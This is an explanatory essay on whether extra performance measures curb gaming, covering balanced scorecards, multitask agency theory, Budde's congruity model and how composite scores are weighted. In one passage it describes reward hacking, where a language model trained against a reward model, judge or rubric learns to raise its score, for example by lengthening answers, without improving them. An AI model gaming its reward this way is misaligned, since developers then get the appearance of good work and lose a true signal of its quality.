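# Does adding more measures curb gaming? Balanced scorecards, composite scores and AI rewards

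## What is a balanced scorecard, and what was adding measures meant to fix?

A balanced scorecard is a set of about 15 to 20 financial and non-financial measures that an organisation uses to track how well it is carrying out its strategy. Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard Business School, and the consultant David Norton introduced it in 1992. They wanted to correct the practice of managing by financial results alone, which arrive late and leave out much that future results depend on. Many organisations have since used scorecards to judge and pay people as well. When people learn to raise a single number instead of doing the job it is meant to measure, a common remedy is to judge them by several, and the scorecard is the best-known example. Accountants and economists have studied for decades whether this works. Researchers who train AI models now face a similar choice, because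 they also use scores to shape behaviour.

A multinational distributor of heating and plumbing products, with about 50,000 employees and thousands of small branches, ran into the problem with a bonus that depended on profit alone. Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, compared branches in its two largest British divisions. Until August 2002, both divisions gave each branch a bonus in proportion to its own profit, and the branch manager divided the money among the staff at his discretion, in consultation with the regional manager. Senior management came to think that the scheme was distorting decisions. Capital investment could change a branch's profit in the bonus period, so managers had reason to delay it or time it to suit the bonus. The firm credited each sale to the branch that made it, so managers also had reason to take business from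 nearby sister branches, which raised their own branch's bonus but did little or nothing for the firm. Management also worried that staff were putting too little effort into customer loyalty and supplier relations, where the return comes later. Griffith and Neely describe management's concerns and the incentives managers faced, but they do not count postponed investments or sales taken from other branches, so their study is better evidence of what the bonus rewarded than of how often anyone acted on it.

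Economists describe such a situation with two roles. The *principal* (here the firm's senior management) pays the *agent* (here the branch manager) to do something, but cannot watch everything he does. The principal therefore relies on a *measure*, a recorded number that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe directly. At the distributor, the goal was the whole firm's long-run profit, and the measure was one branch's recent profit. *Gaming* means raising the measure by actions that do not serve the goal, and it includes neglecting whatever goes unmeasured.

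### The multitask problem

*Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel in IZA World of Labor, gives examples of gaming by manipulation and gaming by neglect. The manipulation was at a large software vendor, whose salespeople earned a higher commission on each deal the more they had already sold that quarter. Completed deals spiked on the last day of the quarter. Discounts ran above 35% at the start and end of the quarter and below 30% in the middle, and the vendor lost 6–8% of its revenue to unnecessarily low prices. The neglect was in American nursing homes after 2002, when a federal agency began to publish some of the quality measures its inspectors collected. Quality improved on the published measures and deteriorated significantly on the unpublished ones, although the underlying study had too little data to tell whether residents were worse off on balance.

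Complaints of this kind go back well before the economic theory. An early one is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. According to Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, Ridgway described interviewers at a public employment service whose superiors counted their interviews, so they rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of each month they picked easy cases while urgent, harder ones waited. Production managers chasing monthly records neglected repairs and maintenance. Steven Kerr gave the pattern its most familiar name in the title of a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

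Economists call this the *multitask problem*, and the standard analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It opens with a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Older models of incentive pay could not represent the opponents' worry because they included only one task, on which an agent could work more or less. When a job has several parts, pay also affects how people divide their attention among them.

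A stripped-down version of their model makes the mechanism plain. Suppose a worker spends time *t₁* on one task and *t₂* on another, and the cost to him depends only on the total, *t₁* + *t₂*. His pay is

*w* = *β* + *α₁x₁* + *α₂x₂*,

where *β* is a fixed wage, *x₁* and *x₂* are imperfect records of the work he did on each task, and *α₁* and *α₂* are the rates of pay attached to them. Assume for simplicity that an hour of work adds one unit to the record of whichever task he works on. A further hour tires him equally wherever he spends it, so he spends it where the rate is higher. An employer who wants both tasks done has to set the two rates equal. If the second task leaves no usable record, *α₂* is zero whatever the employer would like, and any positive *α₁* pulls the worker away from it.

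Noisy measures matter as well as missing ones. A worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept an income that depends partly on luck, and the cost to the employer grows with the noise in the measure and the rate of pay attached to it. Since the two tasks must be rewarded at the same rate, a very noisy measure of the second makes it expensive to reward the first strongly, however precisely the employer can measure the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the case for incentives on one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the agent's time become harder to measure. At the extreme, the best contract is a fixed wage, even where one task has a good objective measure and workers would respond to incentives on it. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to favour either task, and if he is willing to put in a reasonable day's work anyway, he can divide it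 as the employer asks.

Their other main proposal is to divide jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else does the rest. A firm that follows this analysis will often respond to a misleading measure by tying less pay to it or by splitting the work.

Adding measures is a different response, also older than the theory. Martin notes that Ridgway found many authors recommending it by 1956. In *The Practice of Management* (1954), Peter Drucker listed eight areas in which a business needed objectives, including market standing, innovation, profitability, worker performance and attitude, and public responsibility. He called for a "balanced stress on objectives". Ridgway was doubtful, because someone with several measures still has to judge whether the gain from improving one of them outweighs any harm elsewhere in the organisation.

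### Kaplan and Norton's design

The scorecard came out of a 1990 research project with a group of companies. Kaplan writes in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* that the project studied how to measure performance at companies that created much of their value through intangible assets, such as employees' skills or customers' loyalty, which financial accounts record poorly. Several participants built prototype scorecards at pilot sites and reported how people received them and what obstacles they met. Kaplan and Norton (1996) recall in *The balanced scorecard* that the group concluded in December 1990 that the system was feasible and beneficial, though these were firms that had volunteered to try it. The two men published the findings in *Harvard Business Review* in early 1992, and executives began asking them for help.

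Their design sorts the measures into four perspectives, each with its own question:

- **Financial:** how does the firm look to its shareholders? Typical measures are profit, sales growth and cash flow.
- **Customer:** how do customers see the firm? A firm might record satisfaction, retention or late deliveries.
- **Internal:** which processes must the firm do well? Examples are defect rates and the time needed to fill an order.
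- **Innovation and learning:** can the firm go on improving? Measures here include the share of sales from new products, staff skills and staff turnover.

Kaplan and Norton used "balanced" to mean a balance between financial and non-financial measures, short- and long-term objectives, external and internal views of the firm, and lagging and leading indicators. A *lagging* indicator, such as last quarter's profit, records the outcome of past actions, while a *leading* indicator changes earlier and helps to predict that outcome. At the plumbing distributor, a fall in customer retention this month would be a warning of lower profit next year, but a manager whose bonus depended only on profit had no reason to care about it until profit fell.

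Kaplan and Norton wanted managers to derive their measures from strategy rather than collect whatever numbers were at hand. Managers start from the financial result they want and reason backwards. A higher return on capital, for example, may depend on repeat business from loyal customers, loyalty on punctual delivery, punctual delivery on short and reliable processes, and those processes on the skills of the staff. Each link is a hypothesis about cause and effect, and each gets a measure. Firms with different strategies would therefore use different measures, as would two divisions of one firm that serve different markets. The quality of a scorecard depends on these hypotheses. If punctual delivery does not keep customers, rewarding it will not bring the profit.

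In 1992 Kaplan and Norton compared the scorecard to "the dials in an airplane cockpit". A pilot needs to know fuel, airspeed, altitude and bearing together, and could crash by attending to only one of them. They also claimed that a manager who has to look at all the important measures at once can see whether one has improved at the expense of another. One of their examples was time to market, the time a firm takes to bring out a new product. A firm can shorten it by managing development better or by bringing out only products that hardly differ from the old ones, and a manager who watches only that measure cannot tell which has happened.

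This is the main argument for adding measures to guard against gaming. But the manager catches the trick with trivial products only if another measure registers it, such as how much customers value the new products. Otherwise, all the measures can look healthy. A *blind spot* is something that matters, or a way of cheating, that a measure misses. It is *shared* when every measure in the set misses it.

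### How many organisations adopted it

The main surveys, collected by Griffith and Neely, differ widely on how many organisations adopted the scorecard, partly because they counted different things. Two asked about any strategic performance measurement system, not just the scorecard. Gates (1999) found such a system at 81% of respondents in a survey of 113 leading American, European and Asian companies, and Maisel (2001) at 47% of a sample of American management accountants. Surveys of the scorecard itself found lower rates. Rigby (2001) found it at 44% of 214 North American firms, Speckbacher and colleagues (2003) at 26% of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and Marr and colleagues (2004) at 35% of North American organisations.

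Griffith and Neely report that variants of the scorecard had reached up to 70% of firms and organisations worldwide, and the most recent evidence they cite is a 2008 study by Neely, Yaghi and Youell. Because that figure includes variants and is an upper bound, a quarter to a little under a half is a safer estimate for the early 2000s. These numbers are old and don't show how many organisations use scorecards today. They also count every organisation that had a scorecard, regardless of whether or how it was used.

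### Information, evaluation and pay

Gaming depends a great deal on how an organisation uses its scorecard. *Why Measure Performance?* lists eight purposes for which public managers measure performance, from budgeting and control to learning and celebration, and Behn argues that no single measure suits all eight. Three uses need to be distinguished when considering gaming, though firms often treat them as one.

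In the cockpit comparison, the scorecard is information for managers, which a division head reads to find out what is going on and where to look. Kaplan links this to a distinction made in the 1950s by Herbert Simon and colleagues, who sorted the questions that accounting figures answer into how well a unit is doing, which problems deserve attention, and which course of action is best. A manager who uses the measures for his own information has little to gain by distorting them.

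In *evaluation of managers*, a superior reads a subordinate's scorecard and forms a judgment that affects ratings, promotion or a discretionary bonus, so the subordinate can gain by gaming the measures. How well a broad set of measures protects against this depends on how the superior reads it, since a measure the superior ignores has no effect on the judgment.

A *formula for pay* removes the superior's judgment. When the plumbing distributor replaced its profit bonus in one division in August 2002, it chose 17 indicators and graded every branch green, amber or red on each of them every month. Green earned 3 points, amber 1.5 and red nothing, so a perfect month was worth 51 points per employee. In 2003 a point was worth £1 to ordinary branch staff, so each could earn at most £612 a year, around 5% of a typical salary. Kaplan and Norton claimed that a manager can see when one measure improves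 at another's expense, but this gives no assurance under such a formula, because nobody has to look before the bonus is paid. The formula rewards the improvement and withholds pay for the loss at rates its designers fixed beforehand.

Michael Jensen, a critic of the scorecard, accepted that it could inform managers but denied that it could work as an incentive scheme. This distinction affects how to read the distributor's results, since sales and costs both rose but overall profit did not. The firm had introduced several targets, removed the manager's discretion over the bonus and begun sending branches detailed monthly reports, all at the same time, so any of the three could have changed behaviour.

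Employees may not distinguish between the uses, even when they are kept separate on paper. According to a summary on a site about psychological safety at work, the most quoted point in Ridgway's article *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* is that people tend to read even purely informational measures as definitions of what is important in their job. An employee who learns what head office counts may start to produce it even without a bonus.

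Training a language model comes closest to the pay formula. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a measure in the sense above, because nobody can check so many answers by hand. It may come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. It may come from a *judge model*, a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Or the developers may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether a medical answer gives the safe dose, have a judge model check each one, and combine the results into a single reward. All of these can miss things. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, the reward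 model will probably score long answers higher, and training can then lengthen the answers without improving them. Researchers call gaming by an AI system *reward hacking*, and some of them have responded much as the distributor did, by combining several reward models or judges in an *ensemble* or by adding criteria to the rubric. As with the 17 indicators, the question is whether the added scores capture what the first one missed.

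## When can a further measure remove a distortion?

A standard model in economics gives a precise test of whether an added measure captures what the others miss. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) used it to study scorecards as a basis for pay. The model extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of competing tasks to any number of activities and measures. Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed it for an agent who dislikes risk. Budde made the agent indifferent to risk to study misdirected effort by itself.

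### The model

Suppose a job consists of *n* activities, and *a* = (*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) lists how much effort the agent puts into each. A unit of effort on activity *i* is worth *dᵢ* to the firm, so the value of his work is

*V* = *d*′*a* = *d₁a₁* + … + *dₙaₙ*.

The expression *d*′*a* is shorthand for multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The firm cannot pay for *V* directly, perhaps because much of it will appear only years later. It has *m* measures instead. Measure *j* rises by *yⱼᵢ* for each unit of effort on activity *i*, and chance moves it as well:

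*Pⱼ* = *yⱼ*′*a* + *εⱼ*.

Budde calls the numbers in *yⱼ* the measure's *sensitivities*, and *εⱼ* is noise. If each column of a table *Y* holds one measure's sensitivities, the measures together are *P* = *Y*′*a* + *ε*. The agent receives a fixed salary plus *s₁P₁* + … + *sₘPₘ*, where each weight *sⱼ* is the pay per point on measure *j*.

Effort costs the agent *a*′*a*/2, which is half the sum of the squared efforts. Each further unit on an activity therefore costs him more than the last, and work on one activity does not make another harder. He therefore does some of everything that pays, unlike the worker in the simpler two-task version. A further unit on activity *i* costs him *aᵢ* and earns him the sum of its effects on the measures, each multiplied by its rate. He stops where the two are equal, so

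*a* = *Ys*.

His effort is a weighted sum of the columns of *Y*. By changing the rates of pay, the firm can lead him to any pattern of effort that is such a sum, but to no other. The set of these patterns is the *span* of the measures.

The firm would like him to choose *a* = *d*, because effort on each activity is then worth exactly what it costs. Economists call this outcome the *first best*. The surplus, meaning the value of the work less the cost of the effort, is *d*′*a* − *a*′*a*/2, and a little algebra turns this into

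½*d*′*d* − ½(*d* − *a*)′(*d* − *a*).

The first term is the surplus at the first best. The second is half the squared distance between the effort the firm wants and the effort it gets, so the best weights are those that bring *Ys* as close to *d* as possible. Provided no measure is a weighted sum of the others, they are

*s* = (*Y*′*Y*)⁻¹*Y*′*d*,

the same formula a statistician uses to fit a regression line. *Congruity* is the share of the first-best surplus that the firm obtains with these weights:

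*φ* = *d*′*Y*(*Y*′*Y*)⁻¹*Y*′*d* / *d*′*d*.

Congruity runs from 0 to 1. If *d* is drawn as an arrow, it can be split into a part that lies in the span of the measures and a part at right angles to that span. Congruity is the squared length of the first part divided by the squared length of the whole arrow. With a single measure, it is the squared cosine of the angle between *d* and *y*. Budde took the cosine from work by the economist George Baker.

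If the firm chooses the best weights, adding a measure cannot lower congruity, because the firm can give it a weight of zero. The new measure raises congruity only if it responds to effort in a way that no combination of the existing measures reproduces, and if this new direction covers some of the part of *d* that they miss. The number of measures does not show whether either condition holds.

### Worked examples

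Budde's example has two activities of equal value, say selling and after-sales care, so *d* = (1,1). The firm has one measure, with sensitivities (2,1), which responds twice as strongly to selling as to care. At the best rate of pay, 3/5, the agent does 6/5 units of selling and 3/5 of care, while the firm would like one of each. The surplus is 9/10 instead of 1, and congruity is 0.9.

The firm could add a second measure with sensitivities (0,1), which registers only care. If it pays 1/2 per point on each measure, a unit of selling earns 2 × 1/2 = 1 and a unit of care earns 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The agent does one unit of each, and congruity is 1. The second measure has a congruity of only 1/2 when used alone, and adding it to the first raises congruity by 1/10. Budde points out that a measure's contribution may depend on which others the contract includes, so a firm can't judge a proposed measure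 without looking at the ones it already has.

Distortion from a neglected task is harder to remove, because the further measure has to register that task. Suppose three activities are equally valuable, *d* = (1,1,1), and two measures register the first and the second, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). This is a stylised version of the American nursing homes and their unpublished measures. The agent does one unit of each measured activity and none of the third, and congruity is 2/3. If the firm adds an overall score with sensitivities (1,1,0), congruity stays at 2/3, because the score is the sum of the two existing measures. Adding more such scores would not change this. Adding a measure of the neglected task, (0,0,1), raises congruity to 1.

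Cheating works much the same way in the model, as an activity that moves a measure but is worth nothing. Let *d* = (1,0), where the first activity is real work and the second is cheating, and let the only measure be (1,1), so that cheating raises it as much as work does. The best rate of pay is then 1/2, the agent does half a unit of each activity, and congruity is 1/2. Adding a second measure with the same sensitivities changes nothing, because any mixture of the two still rewards work and cheating equally.

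A measure is more useful if cheating raises it less than work does. Adding one with sensitivities of 1 to work and 1/2 to cheating raises congruity to 1, even though cheating raises both measures. The weights that achieve this are −1 on the original measure and 2 on the new one. Real work raises both measures equally, so a gap between them comes only from cheating. Paying 2*P₂* − *P₁* is the same as paying the agent for the new measure and deducting the gap.

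Under this contract the agent loses money for every point on the original measure, which few firms would find easy to explain to their staff. Points systems usually can't impose such a penalty. At the plumbing distributor, for example, no indicator could score below zero. If the firm cannot use negative weights, the best it can do is ignore the original measure and pay 4/5 per point on the new one, which gives a congruity of 4/5. Keeping the original measure at equal weight lowers congruity to 0.64. The added measure still helps, but much of its benefit depended on the firm being able to put a negative weight on the original.

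### What a "balanced" set of measures guarantees

Budde formalized Kaplan and Norton's idea that a full set of measures exposes hidden trade-offs. A set of measures is *balanced* if no change in the agent's effort can alter one measure without also altering another measure or the firm's value *V*.

Budde notes that tracking every number that might affect the firm's objective should achieve balance, but nobody could manage with so many. He therefore also requires the set to be *minimal*, meaning that no measure's sensitivities are a weighted sum of the others' (*Y* has full rank). A minimal set can't have more measures than activities. If it has exactly as many, it can induce any pattern of effort the firm wants. Budde thinks it more realistic to assume fewer measures than activities. The span then leaves out some patterns, so it matters whether *d* is one of them.

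His Proposition 1 has two parts:

- If a set of measures is balanced, some linear pay formula based on it achieves the first best.
- If the set is also minimal, every measure in it has a non-zero weight in the best contract.

Budde uses this result to challenge Kaplan and Norton. In 1996 they worried that a weighted sum of measures could pay large bonuses to a manager who did very well on a few objectives and fell short on others, and they suggested paying only when the manager had reached a threshold on every critical measure. Budde finds no theoretical support for this worry. With a balanced scorecard and the best weights, pay and performance can diverge only by chance. He advises a firm with badly directed effort to check the scorecard and the formula before adding thresholds.

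The proposition is weaker than it looks, because a set of measures can satisfy the definition of balance without protecting the firm at all. In the cheating example with its duplicate, *d* = (1,0) and both measures have sensitivities (1,1). Any action that moves one measure moves the other by the same amount, so the definition holds. Yet every weighting of the two measures rewards work and cheating equally, so congruity is 1/2 and no weights achieve the first best.

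This counterexample is not in Budde's paper, but it is easy to check against his proof. The proof starts from a measure *k* and shows that balance allows us to write its sensitivities as

*yₖ* = *λ*·*d* + a weighted sum of the other measures' sensitivities.

The proof then divides by *λ* to express *d* in terms of the measures, which is possible only if *λ* is not zero. According to a footnote, if the set is not minimal, the weights can be chosen to make *λ* non-zero. That is not possible with two identical measures, because the only solution sets *λ* = 0 and gives the other measure a weight of 1, which just means that the measure equals its duplicate. Balance appears to need full rank, or at least one measure that is not a weighted sum of the others. Under that condition, *λ* cannot be zero for that measure, and the proof works.

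The nursing-home example shows that this problem isn't limited to exact copies. The measures (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) alone fail the test for balance, because an agent who moves a unit of effort from the third activity to the first raises one measure while *V* and the other measure stay the same. If we add the redundant overall score (1,1,0), the same move raises two measures. The set now satisfies the definition of balance, since each measure is a combination of the other two, but congruity is still 2/3. The definition counts movement in a second measure as a sign of real change, but that movement isn't a reliable sign when both measures omit the same activity.

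### Less noise is a different benefit

Economists had an older reason to want further measures. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) found that a firm that already pays an agent according to one outcome can gain by using a second signal if and only if that signal carries information about what the agent did beyond what the outcome reveals. He later called this the *informativeness principle*.

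His example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine will run. The machine can also break down because of a component he doesn't control. If nobody can tell which component failed, his pay can depend only on how long the machine ran, so he bears the risk of failures he didn't cause. If the firm can tell, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the other component failed. An uninformative signal is useless because it would only make his pay more random. An informative signal has some value however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use, because the firm can make his pay depend on it very slightly.

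The gain comes from exposing the agent to less risk. Holmstrom assumes an agent who dislikes uncertain pay, because the incentive problem disappears in his model if the agent is indifferent to risk. Better information, in his words, "provides the same incentives for effort with less loss of risk-sharing benefits". The agent also chooses only how hard to work, so a better measure cannot encourage the wrong activity. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the principle as the central logic of this one-dimensional model and gives a case where it misleads. Removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would make it a more precise record of their own contribution, but he thinks it generally unwise to do so fully, because it would distort investment and other important decisions.

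Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by the two properties in his title. A formula in Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, keeps them apart. For a firm with one measure and an agent who dislikes risk,

surplus = first-best surplus × *φ* × *ψ*, where *ψ* = 1 / (1 + *rσ²*/*y*′*y*).

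Here *r* is the agent's risk aversion, *σ²* is the variance of the noise, and *y*′*y* is the sum of the measure's squared sensitivities. Congruity, *φ*, does not depend on the noise, and the precision factor, *ψ*, does not depend on what the firm wants.

The formula can be used to calculate the effect of a duplicate measure when measures are noisy. In the cheating example, with sensitivities (1,1), let *r* = 1 and the variance be 2. Congruity and *ψ* are then both 1/2, so the firm gets a quarter of the first-best surplus. If the firm averages this measure with a copy that has the same sensitivities but independent noise, the variance falls to 1, *ψ* rises to 2/3, and the firm gets a third. Averaging four such measures gives it two-fifths. However many copies it adds, the firm can't get more than a half, which is the congruity of each copy.

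The copies benefit the firm, but they also increase cheating. A more precise measure exposes the agent to less risk, so the firm ties more pay to it. The best rate per point on the average rises from 1/4 with one measure to 1/3 with two and 2/5 with four. The agent puts as much effort into the trick as into the work, so his cheating rises as much as his work does. The firm accepts this because the extra work is worth more to it than the extra cheating costs.

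A measure's *individual error* is the part of its mistake that no other measure makes, while *shared error* is the part common to every measure in the set. Averaging shrinks independent noise because that noise is individual error. The measures share their response to the trick, so averaging leaves it intact. Noise can also be shared, as when one bad winter depresses every sales figure, and averaging then removes less of it. Adding a measure raises congruity only if the new measure responds to effort differently from the old ones.

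The two benefits also lead to different advice on weights. According to *Aggregated Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021), the standard result of Banker and Datar (1989) is that the best linear combination weights measures by their relative precision and sensitivity. A measure gets more weight if it is less noisy or responds more to what the manager does. In the cheating example without noise, that rule gives the wrong weights. The measure (1,1) responds more strongly to the agent's actions than (1, 1/2), but the best weights are −1 for (1,1) and 2 for (1, 1/2), because part of what (1,1) responds to is the trick.

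Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, found that when an agent dislikes risk and has several activities, the best contract trades off the overall score's congruity with the firm's outcome against the risk it puts on the agent. Making a measure more sensitive to an action does not necessarily increase its weight, even if the measure is perfectly congruent with that outcome.

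Because of the trade-off, a measure can make congruity perfect and still not be worth using. In the example with three activities, suppose the firm adds a third measure with sensitivities (1, 1, 1/100), which barely responds to the neglected task. Congruity rises from 2/3 to 1 because the measures now cover that task, however weakly. But to achieve this congruity, the firm would have to pay 100 per point on the new measure and deduct 99 per point on each of the others. If each measure has independent noise with a variance of 1, the agent's pay has a variance of nearly 30,000, compared with 2 when the firm uses only the original measures at a rate of 1 each. A risk-averse agent would demand a large premium to accept this, so the firm would do better to leave the task almost unrewarded.

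Holmstrom qualified his result by warning that an informative signal may not improve contracts if a firm limits itself in advance to a simple class, such as linear contracts. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, found a similar limit when pay itself is restricted, for example by a minimum. An informative signal may then have no value, because the firm can't adjust pay to reflect it.

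### What the model takes for granted

Perfect congruity rests on assumptions that firms seldom meet in full. One, which Budde relaxes, is that the firm can write every measure into an enforceable contract. Accounting rules give financial figures a legal foundation, but a customer survey has none, and a court may be unable to establish whether the agent met his target. A balanced and minimal scorecard needs every measure on it, so if even one is lost, a formula can no longer achieve the first best. In Budde's two-activity example, losing a measure lowers congruity from 1 back to 0.9. He shows that a discretionary bonus can sometimes restore the first best.

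The cost function affects the index's intermediate values but not the condition for a perfect score. The index treats activities as independent and equally costly, while Budde's 2006 note examines the case where one activity makes another easier. In the earlier example, with *d* = (1,0) and a measure (1,1), suppose the second activity is something like tidying the workshop, which produces nothing itself but makes the first easier. The firm then benefits from some tidying, and congruity rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If *d* lies in the span of the measures, the right weights lead the agent to the first best, whatever form the interaction takes.

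The assumption that the firm knows the sensitivities is more troublesome. In the cheating example, the weights −1 and 2 are right only if cheating moves the second measure exactly half as much as the first. If the true figure is three-quarters, the same contract rewards half a unit of cheating, and the firm gets 3/8 instead of the 1/2 it expected. The firm could correct the weights if it knew the true figure, but it needed measures because it could not observe what the agent was doing.

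The model also assumes that the list of activities is fixed before anyone signs a contract. A trick that nobody has thought of has no entry in *d* or *Y*, and new measures can create new tricks. Suppose the agent discovers a third activity that is worth nothing and does not affect the original measure, but raises the new one by half a point per unit. The contract pays 2 per point on the new measure, so a unit of the new trick earns him 1, as much as a unit of real work. He does one unit of each. The value of his work and the cost of his effort are both 1, so the surplus is zero. Until the firm finds out and resets the weights, it is worse off than it was with the single flawed measure, which gave it a surplus of 1/4. Even if it does reset them, congruity is now 2/3 instead of 1.

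## How are several measures turned into one score, and what can be gamed in the weighting?

The firm in Budde's model knows what each activity is worth and can calculate the best weights. Most organisations know much less, and their measures come in different units, such as pounds of profit, days of delay and marks out of ten in a customer survey. To pay or rank people on all of these, an organisation combines them into one number, a *composite score*. The designer normalises the measures (converts them to a common scale), gives each one a weight, and aggregates them, usually by adding. Each step changes how much a person gains by raising one measure rather than another, and therefore which measures are most rewarding to game.

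### Putting measures on one scale

The traffic lights at the plumbing distributor were one way to normalise. A branch earned 3 points for green whether it had scraped past the line or gone far beyond it, so further improvement earned nothing. Designers of country indices and university league tables more often use the *min-max* method, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe as the most common. If *X* is a unit's original figure, its normalised score is

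*x* = (*X* − *X*min) / (*X*max − *X*min),

so the worst unit gets 0 and the best gets 1, or 100 if the designer prefers a scale of 100.

The reward for improvement then depends on the range. If a firm's branches deliver between 80% and 90% of orders on time, each percentage point is worth 10 points out of 100. If the firm buys a branch that delivers only 20% on time, the range widens to 70 percentage points, and each percentage point is worth only 1.4 points. The older branches' reward for improving punctuality has fallen to a seventh of what it was because of a branch they have nothing to do with, and a manager who notices will put his effort into some other measure.

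The main alternative is to *standardise* each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so that all measures have the same average and spread. Paruolo and colleagues expect this to work less well when a few units have extreme values. Scores from different years are also hard to compare if the average and spread have changed. No linear conversion gives both a fixed range and equal spreads, so the designer has to choose between them.

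### Stated weights and effective weights

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets how many points on one measure make up for the loss of a point on another. People usually read weights as statements of importance instead, and some designers ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the measures, giving more to those that matter more. How far a measure decides who comes top also depends on how much its scores vary and on whether they rise and fall with the other measures.

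Suppose a score gives 50% each to two unrelated measures, one with a standard deviation of 20 points and the other of 5. The first contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100 to the variance of the score, and the second contributes 0.5² × 5² = 6.25. The first therefore accounts for 94% of the variance in people's scores and the second for 6%. These shares are the measures' *effective weights*.

Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean whose index gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Publications have a variance of 7, and the other two have a variance of 1 each. If the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the index's variance and the other two for 1/9 each. The 2011 version of the paper gives 1/63 instead of 1/9, which must be a slip, because the shares of uncorrelated measures add up to one.

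The dean can remove this distortion by standardising the measures, but correlation between them can cause a similar one. Suppose all three measures have equal spread, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications. The squared correlation with the index is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that his publications count for about a third as much as his teaching, although the formula weights them equally.

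Paruolo and colleagues compared the stated and effective importance of measures in six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two well-known university league tables. Stated and effective importance hardly ever matched. In most cases, because of correlations between the measures, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance the designers stated.

Both kinds of weight matter to someone who wants a higher score. In the 50/50 example, an extra point on either measure adds half a point to the score. But moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 10 points through the first measure and 2.5 through the second. If the two moves take similar effort, people will work mostly on the first. Standardising corrects this by making a raw point on the second measure count four times as much as a raw point on the first. This is sensible if the second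 measure is hard to fake. But if people can add a few points to it by pressuring customers who fill in a survey, standardising makes those fake points raise the score much more.

### Compensation between measures

A weighted sum lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. Critics of composite scores call this *compensation*, and some prefer rules that limit it. One such rule is the geometric mean, which for two measures is the square root of their product. Another is the minimum, which counts only the weakest measure. The table compares a manager who scores 90 and 30 with one who scores 60 on both, and shows what the first manager would gain from ten more points.

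| Rule | Score of (90, 30) | Score of (60, 60) | Gain from 10 more on the 90 | Gain from 10 more on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Minimum | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

With an arithmetic mean, a manager who is strong on one measure and weak on another will keep neglecting the weak one if points on the strong one come more easily. A geometric mean rewards improvement most on his weakest measure, and a minimum rewards improvement only there. Both rules therefore discourage a common type of gaming, which is doing only the easy part of the job.

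The stricter rules discourage neglect only if a measure records it, because an unmeasured activity doesn't enter the score under any of the three rules. They also push people hardest towards the measure with the lowest score, which may be the easiest to falsify. If a branch's 30 comes from a customer survey, the manager can raise the score under the minimum rule only by improving service or pressuring customers. Under the mean, the manager could also raise it honestly by improving results on other measures. Min-max normalisation adds another problem because it gives the worst unit on any measure a zero, which makes that unit's geometric mean zero however good its other results are.

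### Thresholds

Kaplan and Norton proposed thresholds, and a manager would earn no bonus until he had reached all of them. Budde replied that the best linear weights on a balanced scorecard make the thresholds unnecessary. The earlier example of selling and after-sales care shows why. With half a unit of pay per point on each measure, the manager's pay equals the value of his work, apart from noise, whatever mix of the two he chooses. If he did two units of selling and no care, he would earn 2 and the firm would receive 2. But in this model that much selling costs him 2 in effort, while one unit of each activity earns the same pay at a cost of 1, so he prefers to do both.

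The reply holds if the value of the work is a sum, as Budde assumes. But if customers return any machine that comes without proper care, the firm gets little from two units of selling alone, and a linear formula still pays for them in full. Kaplan and Norton's worry is reasonable for a firm like that, and for one that has used rough weights because it could not calculate the best ones.

Thresholds create further opportunities for gaming. Suppose a manager receives a bonus *B* if his effort reaches a target *t*, effort *e* costs him *ce*²/2, and there is no randomness. If *B* is at least *ct*²/2, he works exactly up to *t*, because more effort would earn him nothing extra. Otherwise he does nothing. Effort therefore bunches at the target.

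With some luck in the results, the bunching is softer. Matějka and Ray (2014), in *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets*, model a manager with two measures, a target for each and a share *w* of the total bonus *b* attached to each. His effort on a measure satisfies

*e* = (*wb*/*c*) × *g*(*e* − *t*),

where *g* is the probability density of the noise and is highest at zero. The incentive is therefore strongest when effort is right at the target and fades in both directions. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, one more point of effort raises the chance of a bonus by about 8 percentage points for a manager whose expected result is at the target. For a manager 10 points above or below it, the figure is about 1 percentage point. Matějka and Ray conclude that effort can go to the wrong place even when the weights are right, if one target is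 too easy or too hard.

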